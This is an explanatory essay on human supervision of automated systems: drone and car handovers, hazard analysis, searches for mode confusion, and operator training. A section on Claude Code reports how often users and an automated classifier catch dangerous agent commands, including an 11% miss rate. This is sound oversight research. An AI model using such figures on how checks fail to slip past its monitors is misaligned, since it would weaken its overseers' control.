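If there is no alternative, the car can request a handover early, when the planner first predicts the problem. A conventional system sounds an alert only when the problem is imminent. An early request gives the driver longer to look up and understand the traffic, but some predicted problems will never occur. Suppose half of the predicted problems occur and late alerts are never false. Suppose also that drivers take over successfully 95% of the time after an early request and 60% of the time after a late alert. For every two predictions, early requests cause one needless handover and prevent 0.35 failed ones on average. Early requests are therefore better if a failed handover is more than about three times as bad as a needless one. A collision is far worse than that, although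 drivers who receive many needless requests may start to ignore requests.

Li, Sadigh and colleagues treat the same conflict mathematically in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*. According to the summary in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), their controller must warn the person ahead of time and must not demand needless interventions. An algorithm first computes what behaviour of the surroundings would force the controller to fail. While the system runs, the controller checks whether events are following that pattern. If they are, it calls the person at least a minimum number of steps before a possible failure. If they are not, it does not call, even if failure is possible in theory. The minimum has to suit the driver, since eight one-second steps are too few for someone who needs ten seconds.

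When the car hands control to the driver, Wiehr and colleagues want it to pass on its information about the situation, including the reason for the handover. A language component would put this into a message short enough not to overload the driver. The form of the message could depend on the driver's experience and current attention. If the driver doesn't respond, the car might have to take over itself.

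For the pylon drone, a suitable message might be: "The sun is low behind the next six pylons, and my findings there are often wrong. I'm hovering until you choose between a second pass and manual control." It gives the reason, the decision the operator has to make and what the drone will do in the meantime. Afterwards, the operator needs a clear sign of who has control, or the handover itself may cause mode confusion.

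The operator and the machine may both try to take control at once. An operator might take over because of glare, and the software might then resume its route because its confidence is still high. Basich and colleagues avoid such conflicts by assuming that the human always has final authority. That assumption works for a drone that can hover, but not for a car whose driver has fallen asleep.

Wiehr and colleagues implemented a framework that gets its information about the surroundings from AirSim, an open-source driving and flight simulator, but had not yet tested it on drivers. They proposed a study in which drivers busy with another task would approach roadworks in a simulator. Each driver would experience four kinds of handover: a late beep alone, a beep after an early request, a beep followed by an explanation, and a beep after both an explanation and a request. The researchers would measure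 the drivers' mental workload and trust, and interview them. The paper reports no results, so it provides no evidence that early requests or explanations make a handover safer.

The project has since turned to supervising several drones from a control centre, according to *E2*, Perspicuous Computing's description of its current aims. The researchers now want to explain relevant past and foreseeable events as well as the current state, which would help an operator who was watching another drone and missed the start of the problem.

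### How people supervise software agents in practice

Software agents provide much more data on these choices than drones or cars do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's programming agent, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users then had to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

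People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. These users move from verified to supervised autonomy, in Basich and colleagues' terms.

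This may happen because people learn where an agent fails, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more intervention, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users who approve each step also have less reason to interrupt, so some increase would be expected simply because they stopped doing so. The data also don't show how many of the agent's errors the interruptions caught.

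The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain passwords or other access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). Users interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

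Many of the agent's questions were therefore about what the user wanted, which the user knows better than anyone. The catch rate for these questions should be close to 100%, which lowers the threshold for asking. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic also used its own model to classify the reasons and could not inspect the underlying conversations by hand.

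Requests for permission are a much weaker form of oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

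Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a request takes five seconds. By the asking rule, a request at the start of the session is worthwhile if an undetected dangerous command would set the user back more than about 8 hours. Earlier requests make later ones less useful, raising this threshold to about 28 hours after 50 requests.

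Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it labels dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only 6 more.

People may notice more in ordinary work than this result suggests, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that can run for hours without interruption, and it does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests lead people to approve without thinking, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

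Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is consistent with the asking rule when errors are very serious. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Control then passes to a user who may not have looked at the work for an hour, and Anthropic doesn't report how often users catch bad actions in the approval requests that follow.

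## Checking the design for misunderstandings before use

A run of misleading checks led the drone's operator to blame the wind, but false beliefs can also come from the design. Suppose the drone switches to a return mode when its battery runs low, flying home and ignoring the control stick. An operator who has never encountered this mode will push the stick to avoid a tree, and the drone will keep flying towards it. Engineers can find this problem before the first flight by comparing what the drone will do with what an operator is likely to expect.

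Designers can check for misunderstandings by writing out what each party perceives, believes and intends, and asking how each belief could go wrong. They can also describe the machine and the operator's expectations as two small programs and have a computer search for disagreements between them. The computer search is more thorough but needs a much simpler description of the operator.

### A reference architecture for people and machines

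A reference architecture is a template that lists the parts and information flows every design of a certain kind should include. *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for safety-critical systems such as automated cars, operating theatres and cockpits. It is the first of three papers by an overlapping group of German and American researchers. The second covers communication between people and machines, and the third gives the mathematics.

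The architecture describes everything from the viewpoint of one system, which may be a person, a machine, a crew or a whole hospital. Whatever matters to that system or is affected by it belongs to its environment. The other people and machines in that environment have the same structure, so the operator and the drone are each part of the other's environment. Each system has seven layers (the paper gives the number as eight but describes seven).

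| Layer | In the system | In its environment | Example from the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values and norms | Prevailing morals | Not photographing people in their gardens |
| 2 | Reflection on its own beliefs and actions | Laws, regulations and ethical codes | Comparing two photographs of the same joint |
| 3 | High-level planning | Other parties' plans | Inspecting 20 pylons before dusk |
| 4 | Strategy | Other parties' strategies | Choosing the order of the pylons |
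| 5 | Choice of manoeuvre | Other parties' capabilities and movements | Making a second pass from the shaded side |
| 6 | Reflexes and low-level control | Other parties' type and current state | Holding position in a gust |
| 7 | Monitoring of health and integrity | The system's own failures and anything else about itself that it can't control | Estimating the battery charge |

The last row counts the drone's real charge as part of the environment, although it is part of the system, because the drone's software can only estimate it from sensors that may be faulty.

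In this architecture, a "belief" is anything that a person thinks or a machine's software stores about the environment. The ground truth is what an all-knowing observer would see. Damm and colleagues set one requirement for every design: after a limited delay, each relevant belief must be within a certain margin of the truth. If $g$ is the true value of something and $b$ is the believed value, then

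$$|b-g| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{within } \delta \text{ seconds of a change in } g.$$

Both the margin $\varepsilon$ and the delay $\delta$ depend on the goal. An operator deciding whether to start another pylon may only need to know the battery charge to within ten percentage points, and the reading can be a minute old. An operator steering around a tree has to know almost immediately if the stick stops working.

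Every belief also has a confidence level, ideally with a justification. If low sun obscures an oncoming vehicle, a car's software might infer from the vehicle's speed, with medium confidence, that it is a truck. A machine with enough computing power can consider several explanations at once and plan for all of them, whereas people usually work with one explanation and change it when its predictions fail. The drone's operator will therefore probably keep believing that the stick works until it visibly fails.

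When two cooperating parties disagree, the architecture lets them use their confidence levels to merge their beliefs. This is safe only if the confidence is well calibrated. If the drone's software is 95% confident that a pylon in glare is sound, and the operator is 70% confident that it is cracked, the merged belief will probably be that the pylon is sound. The two parties would then agree on the less reliable opinion.

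### Mutual introspection into state, capability and intent

The papers call the insight that each party needs into the other "mutual introspection". The operator has to know the drone's state (which mode it is in), its capability (what it can do with this battery and in this light) and its intent (where it is about to fly). The drone's software has to estimate the same three things about the operator: whether they are attentive, which photographs they can judge, and what they are trying to do.

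Damm and colleagues give the example of an automated car that asks its driver to check whether someone is on the pavement, because rain and darkness have impaired its sensors. The request makes sense only if the car's software has detected this impairment and sensors inside the car indicate that the driver is alert and already watching that area.

Parties may also need beliefs about each other's beliefs. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital wrongly believes that a police station has helicopters and expects it to send them to an explosion. The police station has received the wrong location and expects another station, which it believes is closer, to send one. The architecture sets no limit on how deeply such beliefs can be nested, whereas Zahedi and colleagues stopped at one level. For the drone, one level is enough to reveal a hazard. The operator may expect a warning before the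 drone turns for home, but its designers left the warning out because they expected operators to watch the battery figure.

Introspection depends on messages that arrive in time. In *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II*, Bengler, Damm and colleagues (2024) therefore want designers to specify how much risk follows if a message is missed, how often the information needs updating and how soon the recipient must perceive it. For example, a message that the stick is off must arrive immediately, while one that the battery is at 60% can wait. The parties also need a shared vocabulary. An operator might misread "returning" on the screen to mean that the drone is going back to the previous pylon.

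### Ninety seconds in a Boeing 727 cockpit

To show how the architecture works, Bengler and colleagues apply it to a recording that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins analysed in 1995. Three pilots are in a simulator of a Boeing 727, climbing through 19,000 feet on the way to a cruising altitude of 33,000 feet. The exchange takes about a minute and a half:

1. The captain, who handles the radio, asks air traffic control for permission to climb higher. As the controller starts to reply, the first officer, who is flying, reaches for the knob that sets the altitude alert.
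2. Instead of giving permission, the controller tells the crew to call another frequency, 132.8 MHz. The first officer pulls his hand back.
3. The captain should repeat the frequency to the controller but stays silent. The first officer looks at him, sees that he is unsure and tells him the number. The second officer confirms it.
4. On the new frequency, another controller clears the aircraft to 33,000 feet and asks the crew to climb quickly. The captain repeats the altitude but misses the rest, and the first officer fills him in.

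Bengler and colleagues record each pilot's expectations, beliefs and actions at each step. After the first reply, the captain has heard a frequency but isn't confident enough to use it. The first officer expects him to repeat it. When the captain doesn't, the first officer forms a belief about the captain's belief, tests it with a look and corrects the error, although listening to the controller is not his job at that moment. In the architecture, this correction happens in the reflection layer, where the first officer compares what he expected with what he observes.

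The same seven layers can describe the autopilot. It stores the altitude and heading that the pilots entered, and it compares readings from redundant instruments. But it doesn't take part in the radio conversation, so it could not have detected the captain's silence. Automation has replaced the second officer on most airliners. Engineers who replace a crew member in this way need to know which informal checks that person made, and a layer-by-layer description could reveal them.

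This example shows that the architecture can describe a misunderstanding in detail. It is weaker evidence that the architecture helps engineers discover one, because Hutchins had already explained what happened and the crew had corrected both errors.

### Hazard analysis of the cockpit radio

Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, in Part III of *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, look for misunderstandings that might happen in the same cockpit. They start with a preliminary hazard analysis, a standard method in aviation. Engineers list what could go wrong, with the causes and existing safeguards, and rate its likelihood from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from minor to catastrophic. Together these ratings determine the risk. A high risk is unacceptable, a medium risk calls for redesign where that is reasonably practical, and a low risk needs no further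 action. These are some of the ratings for the radio during a climb:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew can't contact other aircraft or the tower | 1 | Critical | High |
| Pilots misinterpret each other | 4 | Major | High |
| A pilot misses a controller's instruction | 3 | Major | Medium |
| A pilot mishears a controller's instruction | 4 | Major | Medium |
| A pilot doesn't repeat an instruction | 5 | Minor | Low |

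By these ratings, a misunderstanding between two pilots who can hear each other is as serious a risk as a failed radio. However, the second and fourth hazards have the same likelihood and severity but different levels of risk, which breaks the method's rule. The likelihoods are also judgments without data. Damm and colleagues offer the analysis as an incomplete illustration, so its ratings don't reliably indicate the real risks of cockpit radio.

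The last hazard has a low rating because a controller or another pilot will usually correct the mistake. Suppose the captain misses one instruction in 50, and the first officer fails to notice one miss in 20. If these failures are independent, one instruction in 1,000 gets past both of them. But if radio noise causes half of the captain's misses and always prevents the first officer from hearing the instruction too, the rate is about one in 95. Rating hazards one at a time can hide such combinations. Damm and colleagues make a related point with Air France Flight 447, which crashed after frozen speed sensors caused the autopilot to disengage and the pilots took incompatible actions.

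Engineers then carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), focusing on the information that passes between parties. They apply a list of guide words, such as "no", "part of", "late" and "before", to each message. For an instruction that a pilot should repeat, "no" means that the pilot says nothing and "part of" means that the pilot repeats only half. "Before" suggests that a pilot acts on a clearance that hasn't come yet. The first officer's early reach for the knob was a harmless example. The study also separates recognising a word from understanding it, because a pilot may hear an instruction correctly but misinterpret it.

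The same words apply to the drone's message that it is returning home. "No" means the drone turns without sending a message, and "late" means the message appears after the drone has turned. "Part of" means the operator learns that the battery is low but not that the stick is off. Someone could think of these failures without a list, but a list makes it harder to forget one.

### A game in which each player has different rules

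These hazard analyses need only a description of the system's structure. To calculate the consequences of a false belief, engineers also need a mathematical account of how people and machines act on their beliefs. Part III uses game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In most games, the players agree on the rules. Poker players, for example, can't see each other's cards, but they know which moves are allowed. Damm and colleagues give each player a private copy of the game, which may be wrong about which moves are available and what effects they have.

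In the operator's private game, the stick always steers the drone, but in the real game it does nothing once the battery is low. The operator's plan to fly close to a tree and turn away at the last moment therefore succeeds in the private game but fails in the real one. Peter Bennett explored a similar idea in the 1970s under the name "hypergames", although Damm and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work on players with independent private games.

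Four kinds of event can change the situation:

- Time passes. Objects move, and beliefs about them become less certain. If a car's software puts another car's speed between 10 and 10.8 metres per second, its estimate of that car's position spreads by 0.8 metres every second.
- A party's state changes at once, for example when it takes a measurement or receives a message.
- A party makes a decision under its current strategy.
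- A party changes its strategy, because events have changed its beliefs about what it or others can do.

The mathematics combines these changes for all parties, with the probability of each, to define what can happen when the parties act sensibly but hold different beliefs.

The best plan also depends on whether the software predicts how others will react. Damm and colleagues imagine a robot shepherd that has to bring sheep to a pen without wasting energy. If its software treats the sheep's movements as fixed, the best plan is to stand still, because walking uses energy and seems to achieve nothing. If the software predicts that the sheep will follow, the best plan is to walk to the pen. Similarly, if software ignores the operator's reactions, its plan gains nothing from announcing a return home. If it predicts that a surprised operator will use the controls to resist the return, the best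 plan includes a warning.

The three papers illustrate these ideas with examples from driving, surgery, aviation and emergency response. They don't report a trial in which a design team used the architecture on a system in operation, and they don't compare the hazards engineers find with and without it. Damm and colleagues call the mathematical model abstract, acknowledge that no software tools exist for it and present it as a basis for discussion.

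### Virtual twins, and whether the operator has understood

The papers describe virtual twins as highly promising. Damm and colleagues define a virtual twin as a complete digital copy of a system, covering all its layers as accurately as safety requires. A twin of the drone and its surroundings could run alongside the real flight and predict that the battery will force a return in three minutes. A twin of the operator could estimate whether a typical person would notice the battery warning while studying a photograph. Designers could then test many warnings before showing any to people.

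A digital twin of a person can't be complete in any ordinary sense, so Bengler and colleagues ask only for a model that reproduces the perception, thinking and movement that matter for the task. They cite a driving study by Held and colleagues in which a simulated driver adequately reproduced the effects of doing two mental tasks at once. Insights from the twin are only as good as the model. One way to test the model is to compare how the person and the twin behave on the same task, but this can miss a false belief. Until a tree appears in the drone's path, an operator who knows the stick is off may behave just like one who wrongly believes it works but is content with the route, because both will leave the stick alone.

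Bengler and colleagues conclude that a machine has to ask operators to confirm that they have understood a message, as pilots do by repeating instructions. Eye movements, heart rate and brain activity can indicate overload or frustration, but not what the operator believes, and someone who has misunderstood without noticing may show no sign of trouble. However, an operator who repeats "return mode" may have heard the words correctly and still expect the stick to work. It would be more informative to ask, during training or a design trial, what the drone will do if someone pushes the stick to the left.

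### Searching for mode confusion with a computer

Engineers can compare a machine's design with a simple model of its operator and check every case for a mismatch. An automation surprise occurs when a machine behaves differently from what its operator expects, and mode confusion is a common cause. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes both the cockpit automation and the pilot's mental model as finite state machines, which are lists of states and the events that lead from one state to another. A technique called model checking can then search for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

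The drone's machine model has three states. When piloted, it follows the stick and hovers when the operator lets go. In return mode, it flies home whatever the stick does, and once it lands, it stays put. The operator's model has only two states, flying and landed, and in flight the stick always works. The search goes like this:

1. Start with the pair of initial states, here "piloted" for the drone and "flying" for the operator.
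2. For every action that the operator could take, compare what the machine would do with what the operator's model predicts.
3. If they differ in a way that matters for the task, report the events that led to this pair.
4. For every event that could happen next, work out the new pair of states and add it to the list if it isn't there yet.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no pair on the list is left to check.

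The design passes if, for every pair $(m,u)$ that the search can reach and every action $a$,

$$\text{response}(m,a) = \text{prediction}(u,a).$$

While the drone is piloted, the operator's model matches its behavior. When the battery runs low, the drone switches to return mode, but the operator's model stays in "flying" because it doesn't include this event. If the operator then pushes the stick to the left, the model predicts a left turn, but the drone flies straight on. The search reports the sequence that leads to this mismatch, in which the battery runs low and then the operator pushes the stick. It also finds that the operator expects the drone to hover when they let go of the stick, whereas it flies home.

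One repair is to have the screen show "Returning home, stick off" and a tone sound when the drone changes mode. The operator's model then needs a third state, which it enters when the message appears. If the engineers run the search again and assume the operator notices and understands the message, the mismatches are gone. Both come back if the engineers allow for a missed message. An operator who reads the message still can't steer around the tree, because the stick is off.

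The designers could instead change the drone's behaviour so that the stick works in return mode and the drone continues home when the operator lets go. The operator's original belief about the stick would then be true, and the operator could avoid the tree without learning anything new.

| Design | Pushing the stick on low battery | Letting go on low battery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mismatch | Mismatch |
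| New display | Match, if the operator notices the message | Match, if the operator notices the message |
| New behaviour | Match | Mismatch |
| Both repairs | Match | Match, if the operator notices the message |

Making both repairs is best here, but with the new behaviour an operator could steer away from home until the battery is empty. If the designers prevent this by limiting the stick again when the charge becomes critical, they create another mode, which the search must also cover.

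In the early 2000s, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a general method of this kind, which also models the display and the distinctions that matter for the task. It identifies three kinds of fault. The operator may be wrong about which mode the machine is in, may count on an action that is not available, or may not know about one that is. The drone's dead stick is an example of the second fault, and a hidden button for cancelling the return would be an example of the third.

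Sébastien Combéfis and colleagues later gave a precise condition for an adequate operator's model. In every situation, the model must include exactly the commands the machine accepts and everything the machine might do by itself. It may also include machine actions that never happen, since being prepared for them does little harm. They developed algorithms that generate the smallest such model, and its size indicates how much an operator has to learn. If it has 40 states, simplifying the machine would probably help more than training the operator.

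Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied the method to an incident from a simulator study of the MD-88 airliner. The crew had set the autopilot to level off at an assigned altitude, but a later change to the climb settings cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft climbed through the altitude. The analysis showed that the method can reproduce a known automation surprise. Rushby treats each scenario the search finds as a reason to consider changing the design, training materials or procedures.

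### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 involved the same kind of mismatch as the drone's stick. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good weather, and it was too high. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the events that led to the mismatch were these:

1. To descend faster, the pilot who was flying selected a mode called flight level change. The altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb.
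2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to maintain speed, into a mode called "hold", in which it no longer controlled the speed.

The pilot was experienced but new to the 777, and believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow, as it would have in most modes. The speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and the aircraft hit a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

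In a comparison of state models, the machine model would have one state in which the autothrottle protects the speed and another in which it doesn't, while the pilot's model would have only the first. If the engineers had included this exception in the machine model, a search would find that the three steps above lead to a disagreement between the models. The engineers could have known about the exception before the accident, because test pilots from the American and European regulators had already questioned it in the Boeing 787, a newer aircraft with similar logic.

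The display showed the word "hold", but the crew still did not realise that nothing was controlling the speed. The display repair for the drone could fail in the same way, since a message helps only an operator who notices it and knows what it implies. The investigators recommended better training and documentation, but also a review of how the 777 controls its speed and work on better warnings.

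Mode confusion was only one cause of the accident. The investigators also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, failing to monitor the speed and abandoning the landing too late, and they named fatigue as a contributing factor. Even a pilot with the same false belief could have added thrust in time by watching the speed. A design check could have removed the mode confusion, but not the other causes.

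### Where the search falls short

The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system, a problem researchers call state explosion. Ten settings with two positions each have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion, even before the search pairs them with the operator's states. Quantities such as battery charge and wind speed make the problem worse because they vary continuously and don't divide naturally into separate states.

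Engineers therefore simplify the model, and may leave out the detail that causes the misunderstanding. Suppose the drone turns back when it has just enough charge to get home, which is 20% on a calm day and 35% in a headwind. If the model used a fixed limit of 20%, engineers would conclude that an operator can predict the return from the battery figure. But even an operator who knows about the return mode can't tell from that figure alone whether the drone has entered it.

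Simulation can include such details, but it covers only the flights someone simulates. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to find problems between pilots and automation early in the design. For the drone, model checking could find a suspicious sequence of modes, and a simulation could then test whether it happens with realistic winds and batteries.

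Learned components are harder to check because their behaviour can change without any change of mode. When glare makes the drone's classifier unreliable, the software stays in the same mode, so a search through its modes misses the problem. If testing has already shown that glare causes failures, engineers can add "glare" to the model as a condition, but they can't do this for causes of failure that nobody has found. Software agents built on language models have the same difficulty, though the ordinary software around them often has clear modes. Even if engineers can't list everything a programming agent might do, they could check whether its users can always tell if it needs their approval before acting.

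The operator's model is also an assumption. Rushby suggests getting it from human factors experts or training materials, but operators may not have read the materials or may have forgotten them, and during a task they may use only part of what they know. If a search finds no mismatch, the design is safe from mode confusion for an operator whose beliefs match the model exactly. A mismatch is more informative, since more than one person will probably hold a belief that the manual encourages.

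Designers can make the assumption less arbitrary by asking people who have read the manual to predict what the drone will do, then running the search with each set of answers. This may take more interviews than a small design team expects. If one in five operators has a particular false belief, interviews with ten randomly chosen operators will miss it about 11% of the time. If only one in twenty has it, ten interviews will miss it about 60% of the time, and 59 interviews are needed to bring that below 5%.

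## Teaching the operator the machine's limits, and updating after changes

Interviews may show that the drone's operators blame the wind for its errors, or expect the control stick to work while it flies home on a low battery. If the designers can't make such a belief true by changing the drone, they have to change the belief. These are the main ways to do it:

| Method | What it conveys | Example for the drone | Main cost |
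|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | General facts about behaviour and limits | "One finding in five is wrong in glare" | Testing the machine, and reading time |
| Chosen examples | What a failure region looks like | Photographs with the drone's finding and the true answer | Labelled data and training time |
| Practice together | How the machine behaves and how to respond | A training flight at sunset | More training time, and somewhere safe to fail |
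| Display during use | The conditions right now | A marker for the sun's position | Attention at every decision |
| Explanation | The reason for one decision | "I'm photographing this pylon from the shaded side because of the sun" | Attention, and the risk of persuading someone wrongly |

### Reading about the machine, or practising with it

A model card is a short document that describes a machine-learning model and its performance. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested whether a similar document helps people work with an autonomous aircraft. In their simulation, 60 participants each flew one aircraft while rule-based software flew another. Each pair had four minutes to identify targets and find out what weapons the hostile ones had, which meant flying within range of those weapons. The software's aircraft took less damage, so giving it the dangerous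 work made sense.

Twenty participants read a six-page card about the software's rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 flew a practice round with it, and 20 did neither. The groups' average scores over the next four rounds were almost the same, at 1,287 with the card, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither. On a quiz about what the software would do in three situations, the groups averaged 1.85, 1.84 and 1.50 correct answers, which was not a significant difference either.

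With groups of 20, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the readers clearly hadn't absorbed everything. The software prioritized a quarter of the map only if that quarter held at least seven more targets than any other. On the quiz question about a lead of six, 45% of the readers answered correctly. Most participants thought the formulas behind the software's priorities were too complex to use during the game.

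Both kinds of preparation led participants to send the software after weapons more often, mainly in the first two rounds, and the unprepared group later moved towards the same strategy. Participants who read the document adopted it fastest but tended to stick to it too rigidly. Leaving all the dangerous work to the software protected a score of about 1,300 but lost them any chance of the bonus for finishing early, because the software couldn't identify every weapon alone in time. Participants who had practised were more willing to try the automatic mode, though they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured training and free experimentation.

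*Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) reports preliminary results showing a larger effect of information. Participants made decisions on a map with an AI teammate, and a quiz checked that they had understood their instructions. Scores were 12.8% lower when participants had incomplete information about the task, and 22.2% lower when they had incomplete information about both the task and the AI. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so some of the gap between them could be chance. Giving the AI an accurate model of the user saved the user about 8 seconds and 5 clicks but did not significantly raise scores. In this experiment, the quality of decisions therefore depended more on the person's mental model than on the AI's.

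In another of their experiments, users judged an AI's accuracy fairly well overall but tended to class it as either "good" or "bad". An operator who does this with the pylon drone will check too much in clear light or too little in glare. Giving only one overall accuracy figure on the card makes that mistake more likely.

Practice can also teach the machine about the person. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013), Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah had 36 people train with a robot for a task in which the person places screws and the robot drills them. In cross-training, the person and robot swapped roles in a virtual version of the task, so the robot's software could learn how the person wanted the drilling done. The comparison group trained the robot by rewarding good actions. In the real task, pairs who had cross-trained spent 71% more time moving simultaneously, and the person waited 41%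 less.

Nikolaidis and Shah measured coordination on a simple task and did not test whether people caught a robot's errors. Their training method could be adapted to drone oversight by having the operator classify a set of photographs alone and then review the drone's findings on the same set. The operator would learn where the drone fails, and the software would get a first estimate of which cracks the operator can see.

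### Chosen examples, with and without the rule

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose examples for a short training session. They assume that people treat a new case as they have learned to treat similar ones. An algorithm builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one that should most reduce the pair's errors. If people also generalise each lesson no further than it holds, the result can't be much worse than the best possible set of the same size:

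$$L(\text{chosen}) \le \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)L(\text{best}) + \tfrac{1}{e}\,L(\text{none}).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, such as the number of errors left, after training with the chosen set, the best set or no examples. Without examples, an operator who wrongly checks windy photographs leaves 7.9 errors a shift. If the best set would cut this to 2.4, the chosen set would leave at most 4.4.

Real learners were less predictable in an experiment with 150 crowd workers. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty participants first worked through nine chosen examples. After each, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting cases, then wrote down a rule. They scored 58.2 out of 100 on the test, compared with 57.6 for an untrained group that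 had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Only 25 of the 50 wrote correct rules, such as that the AI was good at a particular topic. They scored 62.8, while the other 25 scored 53.5. The lesson may not explain the whole gap, because people who work out a rule may also be better at answering questions. Half of the participants missed a pattern that had no exceptions, so operators may have even more trouble learning the failure region of a drone that is right four times out of five there.

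The obvious remedy is to tell people the rule. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this as follows:

1. People do the task with and without the AI, and the researchers record their answers and when they rely on it.
2. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people's habits cost the most accuracy.
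3. A language model describes each group in words. It then revises the description using cases that the first attempt wrongly included or left out.
4. A new user tries one case from each group and learns whether they and the AI were right. The user then sees the rule, the accuracy of people and AI in that group, and more examples.
5. The user repeats the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested this by asking participants, about 50 in each condition, whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. People alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%. People working with the AI were right 77.2% of the time without the lessons and 82.6% with them, a significant improvement. The lessons also cut the time per image from 7.8 seconds to 5.9. Everyone had already seen a card with accuracy figures, so the gain came from what the lessons added to it.

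It's less clear that these particular rules made the difference. A simpler training session that used other groups of images and no written rules produced 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no lessons, but the 2-point gap between the two kinds of training could also be chance. On a second task, multiple-choice exam questions, the lessons had no effect (74.4% with them, 75.0% without). The AI was 20 points better than people at these questions, and the short explanations shown with its answers often revealed when it was unsure, so there may have been little left to teach.

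The card for the traffic-light task also had a flaw that designers could easily repeat. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, but a person trying to find out whether there is a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. Designers have to describe a failure region using something the operator can see before knowing the answer. They could use "the camera faces a low sun", for example, but not "the steel has a hairline crack" if the crack is what the operator is trying to find.

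### Displays during use

Training can teach an operator that glare causes errors, but a busy operator may still not notice that the sun has moved behind the next pylon. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) studied the effect of showing people such conditions before a machine gives its advice. Participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the angle of entry, and part of this group also had to answer questions about that information. The rest went straight to six charts of the proposed landing. Everyone made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

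In the first phase, 90 people worked with an AI that was always right. Before they saw its recommendation, the answers of participants without the background information matched it 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for those with the information. After seeing the recommendation, all groups matched it about 90% of the time, so those with less information did as well as the others by following the AI.

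That strategy failed in the second phase, where another 90 people worked with an AI that was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. The more background information participants had, the less often they accepted wrong advice ($p = 0.0006$). Each person received four wrong recommendations, and even the best-informed group accepted about 40% of them. People with the information also reported more effort and mental demand.

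Srivastava and colleagues conclude that it improved participants' mental model of the AI. But it may only have helped them judge the landing, since bad weather was relevant to both. Either would help someone reject wrong advice, but only an operator who has learned when the machine fails can safely stop checking its work in other conditions.

Displays that tell people what to do have been less successful. Mozannar and colleagues also showed the relevant rule on screen whenever a case fell into one of the groups. For people who had taken the traffic-light lessons, the display added 1.7 seconds per image, and accuracy was 79.9% with it and 82.6% without it. In the exam task, people who saw the rules on screen without taking the lessons scored 69.8%, about 5 points below people given no rules, though after correction for multiple tests this difference could be due to chance.

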